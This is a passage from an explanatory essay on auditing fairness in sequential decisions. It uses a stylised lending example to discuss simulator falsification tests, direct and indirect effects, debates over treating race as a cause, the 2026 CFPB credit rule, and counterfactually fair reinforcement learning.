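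### Checking against real trajectories

The pooled simulator would match the real averages overall but not within each group. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) recommends comparing simulated and real outcomes given the state and action, which is a stricter check than comparing only their overall distributions. This kind of audit should also make the comparison separately for each group. In group 0, for example, 70 percent of approved applicants in good standing remain so, but the pooled simulator predicts 82 percent.

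A mismatch of this kind could also come from unrecorded confounding, because the lender chose whom to approve, while the simulator is meant to predict what would happen if it approved everyone in good standing. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues developed a test that allows for any amount of such confounding in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023). They explain that, without further assumptions, observational data can never establish that a simulator predicts the effects of actions correctly, but can sometimes prove that it does not.

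Their test fills in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values. The lender approves 80 percent of people in good standing. In group 0, 70 percent of those approved keep their standing, which is 56 percent of everyone in good standing. The other 20 percent might all have kept it with a loan, or none of them might have. If everyone were approved, between 56 and 76 percent would keep their standing, so the pooled simulator's prediction of 82 percent must be wrong. In group 1, the range is 72 to 92 percent, so the same prediction passes, and an auditor who tested only that group would miss the error.

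The range is as wide as the share of people who did not receive the actions in question, so it is less informative for long or rare sequences of actions. Cornish and colleagues narrow it by looking at subgroups in which a sequence was common, including subgroups defined by what happened during the sequence.

They applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They used 5 percent of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about the patients' first four hours, and tested these on the rest. The data contradicted the simulator on 10 physiological quantities. Its values were consistently too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Comparing simulated and recorded values directly could mislead, since the test rejected the simulator in one case where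 the two were close but not in another where they were further apart.

Passing the test is weak evidence when the ranges are wide. A simulator in which loans help borrowers would also pass in the town where loans had no effect and the lender secretly looked at savings. Randomising some decisions would reveal that error. If the lender changes its rule, the auditor can also simulate the new rule using a model learned under the old one and compare the results with what happened to each group. However, a change in the economy could make a good simulator fail this comparison, and Cornish and colleagues caution that their own test also assumes conditions do not change between testing and use.

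These checks do not test how the noise in one world relates to the noise in another. If an effect depends on this relation, the auditor can run several versions of the simulator code that have the same probabilities and report how much the results differ.

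## What a nonzero effect shows about unfair treatment

An auditor can estimate an effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about who treated whom unfairly. In the per-step split, the mediator includes the lender's decision, so the indirect effect includes any favouritism by the lender. Suppose the lender openly favoured group 1 by adding 10 percentage points to each member's chance of approval. After one decision, the indirect effect would rise from 0.104 to 0.124, but the direct effect would stay at 0.144. An auditor who took "direct effect" to mean "direct discrimination" would miss the favouritism and might blame the lender for a job market it does not control.

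### Whether race or sex can be a cause

A group audit treats group membership as a cause, which some statisticians reject. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause must be something a person could in principle receive as a treatment in an experiment, such as a loan. Race does not qualify, because on his account a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. Kohler-Hausmann quotes his conclusion that "an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment" in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019).

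Pearl and others reply that practical obstacles don't matter. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes this position as defining the effect of race by an imagined intervention that simply sets the race variable to some value. Deng and colleagues take the same view in a footnote, where they accept that changing somebody's identity is generally infeasible but hold that suitable structural assumptions still allow reliable estimates. This explains why being unable to run the experiment need not matter, but leaves open which of a person's other features would change along with their race.

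Other researchers replace race with something an experimenter could vary. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* describes two such proposals. One is to vary the decision-maker's perception of race, and the other is to treat race as a cluster of components and vary those.

The perception approach underlies experiments that change only the name on an application. A researcher who ran one with our lender would find no effect on approval, despite the gap of 0.248 in later standing. If the researcher also recorded the loan terms offered, and the names affected them, the experiment could detect the source of the 0.044 that we attributed to those terms.

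VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, describe a way to interpret regression coefficients for race causally, as the disparity that would remain after a hypothetical change to socioeconomic status rather than to race. They stress that a coefficient's meaning depends on whether the analyst controls for status early or late in life. Timing also matters in the lending example. If we raised group 0's starting standings to group 1's level, 0.231 of the 0.273 gap after two decisions would remain. If we instead equalised standings just before the second decision, 0.159 would remain. The later change removes more because it also reverses the effects of the first round's unequal dynamics.

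### The objection to "changing only race"

Kohler-Hausmann's objection concerns what race is, not what experimenters can manipulate. Most scholars say they accept that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, colonisation, segregated housing and immigration law. Kohler-Hausmann argues that if they are, race is not a separate trait like skin colour that we can switch while everything else about a person stays the same. Racial categories also shape what a person's other characteristics mean. For example, two borrowers in bad standing may have identical records even though one defaulted after years of easy credit and the other never had access to a mainstream bank.

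On this account, discrimination is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling an action discriminatory therefore requires a theory of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what counts as fair treatment given those categories, and a causal effect provides neither theory.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the objection to perceived race. Studies have found that names associated with Black Americans also lead people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher who holds these beliefs constant may be removing part of the perception of race itself, and is making a moral judgement that acting on those beliefs is not discrimination.

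Suppose loan officers who see only a name and an income approve 60 percent of applicants with one kind of name and 45 percent with the other. When the form also includes a full credit file, they approve 55 and 52 percent. The effect of the name is 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Both figures are correct, and which one measures discrimination depends on whether officers should be allowed to act on a guess about an applicant's finances based on the name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but they ask researchers to state and defend such assumptions instead of presenting the result as value-free.

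The objection leaves the lender's figures unchanged, but we can no longer call the direct effect of 0.144 "the effect of race alone", and we need a separate argument before calling it discrimination. The dispute continues. Hu describes equating race's causal effects with discriminatory effects as a "very popular" approach in the draft book chapter *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*.

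### What a policy audit avoids

Taking the policy as the cause avoids much of this dispute, because group membership is then used only to sort people. The lender could change its policy, so the policy meets Holland's condition for a cause.

The auditor still has to decide who belongs to each group. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case where the US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert had two observers sit in parked cars, count drivers who broke traffic laws, and judge which of them looked Hispanic. In 2015, the judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no stated standard, and the department lost the case. Classification errors also distort the estimates. If a tenth of the people recorded in each group belonged to the other, and the errors were otherwise random, the lender's state-carried difference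 of 0.027 would appear as 0.022.

A policy audit also does not show why a loan is worth more to group 1. Without knowing that, we cannot tell whether the lender, an employer or a government should have acted differently, even though we know that the lender's decisions widened the gap.

### Deciding which routes are unfair

The definitions of direct and indirect effects don't determine which causal routes are objectionable. The gap after the lender's second decision is 0.273. An auditor who accepts differences arising through credit standing and approvals would count 0.144 of it as unfair. An auditor who accepts no difference between the groups would count all of it, and one who cares only whether the lender treats people in the same standing alike would count none. All three could be using the same diagram and data. Path-specific methods keep only the effects along paths "deemed 'fair'",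 according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), so someone has to decide which paths are fair.

A single arrow can combine acceptable and unacceptable influences. Good standing today adds 0.4 to the chance of good standing next year. Part of that increase may come from savings the borrower still has, and part from a credit bureau's failure to delete a mistaken default. The diagram shows both mechanisms as one arrow from current to later standing, but few people would consider them equally acceptable.

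Reasonable people can disagree about whether the state-carried difference of 0.027 is unfair. The lender could defend it as a business necessity, meaning that a legitimate business purpose justifies the unequal result. The lender applies the same rule to everyone. Credit standing helps predict repayment, and a lender that ignored it might lose enough money to have to stop lending. Both groups are better off than they would be without the loans, and most of the difference arises because loans help group 1 more.

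A critic could describe the same difference as compounded disadvantage. Suppose group 0 started behind because banks had refused for decades to lend in its neighbourhoods. The lender now refuses more loans because of the resulting bad standing, and each refusal makes good standing less likely next year. The lender did not commit the original wrong, but it profits from a rule that prolongs the damage. If both groups had started with 40 percent in good standing, the state-carried difference would have been 0.018, so about a third of the 0.027 comes from the unequal start. If the lender offers group 1 cheaper terms, it cannot attribute the remaining 0.018 entirely to others.

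Evidence could narrow the disagreement by showing how well standing predicts repayment, who sets the loan terms, why group 0 started behind, and whether another rule would earn nearly as much with a smaller difference. But people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a lender has any duty to avoid prolonging a wrong that others committed.

### Equal outcomes through unequal treatment

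Deng and colleagues claim that unfair dynamics make unequal treatment necessary for long-run equality, which is true of the lending example but not of every unfair environment. Suppose group membership affected only the value of a loan, and the job market were the same for everyone. A lender that refused everybody would then treat both groups the same and leave a third of each in good standing in the long run, though it would help nobody.

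With the original dynamics, the long-run results are as follows.

| Rule | Good standing, group 0 | Good standing, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 0.407 | 0.708 | 0.301 |
| Approve only people in bad standing | 0.429 | 0.625 | 0.196 |
| Never lend | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Approve all of group 0, usual rule for group 1 | 0.500 | 0.708 | 0.208 |
| Approve all of group 0 and none of group 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

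No rule that ignores group can bring the gap below 0.167, and reaching that figure means never lending. Approving only people in bad standing would narrow the gap by about a third and leave group 0 slightly better off, but it would make group 1 worse off and could ruin the lender. A lender with enough money could narrow the gap without making group 1 worse off by approving everyone in group 0 and keeping the usual rule for group 1, but it would have to use group membership openly.

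### American credit law since July 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by characteristics such as race, sex and religion. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the act's regulations, issued a final rule that changes how the law applies to both halves of the conflict.

The first change concerns the "effects test", which the regulations had recognised since 1977. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral rule with unequal results even if it did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the act does not provide for this test, so a gap in approval rates or a state-carried effect would not be enough to show a violation under the revised regulation. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if it functions as a proxy "designed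 or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. For example, a lender that began approving only people in bad standing to help one racial group could be at risk, even though its rule never mentions race.

The other change concerns compensation through special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders may run for people who would otherwise not get credit. Until 2026, a for-profit lender could limit such a programme to a racial group if it met certain conditions. The new rule forbids for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use characteristics such as religion or age, but must show that each participant would otherwise not have received the credit because of that characteristic. A for-profit lender therefore could not legally approve everyone in group 0 on the basis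 of race. The rules for government and non-profit programmes did not change, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but it may not last. Housing advocates and other organisations sued in May, arguing that the act itself permits liability for unequal effects. The CFPB relies on the act's wording, which lacks the "effects-based language" that courts have found in other anti-discrimination laws, but a 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are scheduled to run until January 12, 2027.

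An audit's legal significance also depends on the field. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has recognised claims based on unequal effects in employment and housing. A finding that could support a case against an employer might not support one against a credit card company.

### Counterfactual fairness in repeated decisions

Counterfactual fairness applies to a policy's decisions, not their results. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* defines it for repeated decisions as follows. Let $H_t$ be a person's recorded history, $z$ their group and $\bar a_{t-1}$ the decisions they have received so far. A policy passes at step $t$ if, for every other group $z'$ and every action $a$,

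$$P\big(A_t(z', \bar a_{t-1}) = a \mid H_t\big) = P\big(A_t(z, \bar a_{t-1}) = a \mid H_t\big).$$

The person keeps the same noise terms and the same past decisions in both worlds. Without fixed past decisions, the definition would depend on whatever policy produced the records. Fixing them also means the policy need not make up for earlier unfairness. If a lender refused a member of group 0 last year because of their group, that person is also refused in the world where they belong to group 1. The paper's appendix gives a stricter definition that requires equal probabilities whatever the past decisions had been, but it lowers the best achievable reward.

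The method builds a policy that passes by estimating the state each person would have had in every group. Suppose starting credit scores average 600 in group 0 and 640 in group 1. A member of group 0 with a score of 620 would have had 660 in group 1, so the policy receives the pair (620, 660). It receives the same pair for a member of group 1 with a score of 660, so both people have the same chance of a loan.

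For later steps, let $\hat\mu(s,a,z)$ be the predicted next state. The estimated state in group $z'$ is

$$\hat s_t(z') = s_t - \hat\mu(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, z) + \hat\mu\big(\hat s_{t-1}(z'), a_{t-1}, z'\big).$$

Suppose the lender refuses the first applicant, and that after a refusal the average score stays the same in group 0 but rises by 5 points in group 1. If the applicant's actual score rises to 625, it is 5 points above the prediction, so the applicant's estimated score in group 1 is $660 + 5 + 5 = 670$.

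The paper proves that a policy is counterfactually fair if it uses only these sets of states, the corresponding rewards and the past decisions. If the dynamics stay the same over time, a policy that uses only the current set of states can do as well as any policy in this class. The proofs assume that each person's noise terms can be recovered exactly from their history. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the states by rank matching. Both papers prove bounds on the remaining unfairness, and these bounds tighten as the state estimates become more accurate.

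A US lender probably could not use either method for race or sex. The adjustment uses group membership, even though the policy never receives it. A member of group 1 with a score of 620 produces the pair (580, 620), so two applicants with identical scores can get different decisions because of their groups. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a statistically based credit scoring system may use age as a variable but no other protected characteristic.

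Both papers applied their methods to the opioid study, which had 207 patients. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if a patient belonged to the other group. Zhang and colleagues obtained these averages over 50 runs:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses group membership | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Ignores group membership | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
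| 2025 method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Random decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring group membership removed much of the unfairness, and rank matching removed more for every characteristic except sex. However, both papers had to estimate the unfairness, because nobody can observe what a patient's pain score would have been in another group. Zhang and colleagues estimated it with their own rank-matching procedure, which may favour their method. For ethnicity, they found the 2025 method slightly less fair than ignoring group membership (0.18 compared with 0.17), whereas the 2025 paper, which used a different model of the missing scores, found it fairer (0.16 compared with 0.21).

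The results also show little about how much value a policy loses by being fair. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis by ethnicity, the estimated value of the policies, based on patients' reported opioid risk, ranged only from 56.92 for random decisions to 57.36 for the policy that ignored group membership. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.7.

Random decisions always pass the counterfactual test, because nobody's chance of any action depends on anything about them, but they can still have unequal effects through the state. Suppose our lender approves half of all applicants by lottery. The first-round loans raise good standing by 0.05 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1, and four tenths of each increase lasts to the next step. Compared with never lending, the state-carried effect is therefore 0.02 in group 0 and 0.04 in group 1. At the second decision,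 the lottery widens the gap by 0.07 in total, from 0.172 to 0.242.

A policy can also treat people differently by group and still have the same state-carried effect in each group. If the lender approved 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1 at random, the first loans would raise good standing by 0.08 in both groups, and the state-carried effect would be 0.032 in each. This policy fails the counterfactual test because a person's chance of a loan depends on their group. If the groups were racial, a commercial lender in the United States could not legally use this policy but could use the lottery.
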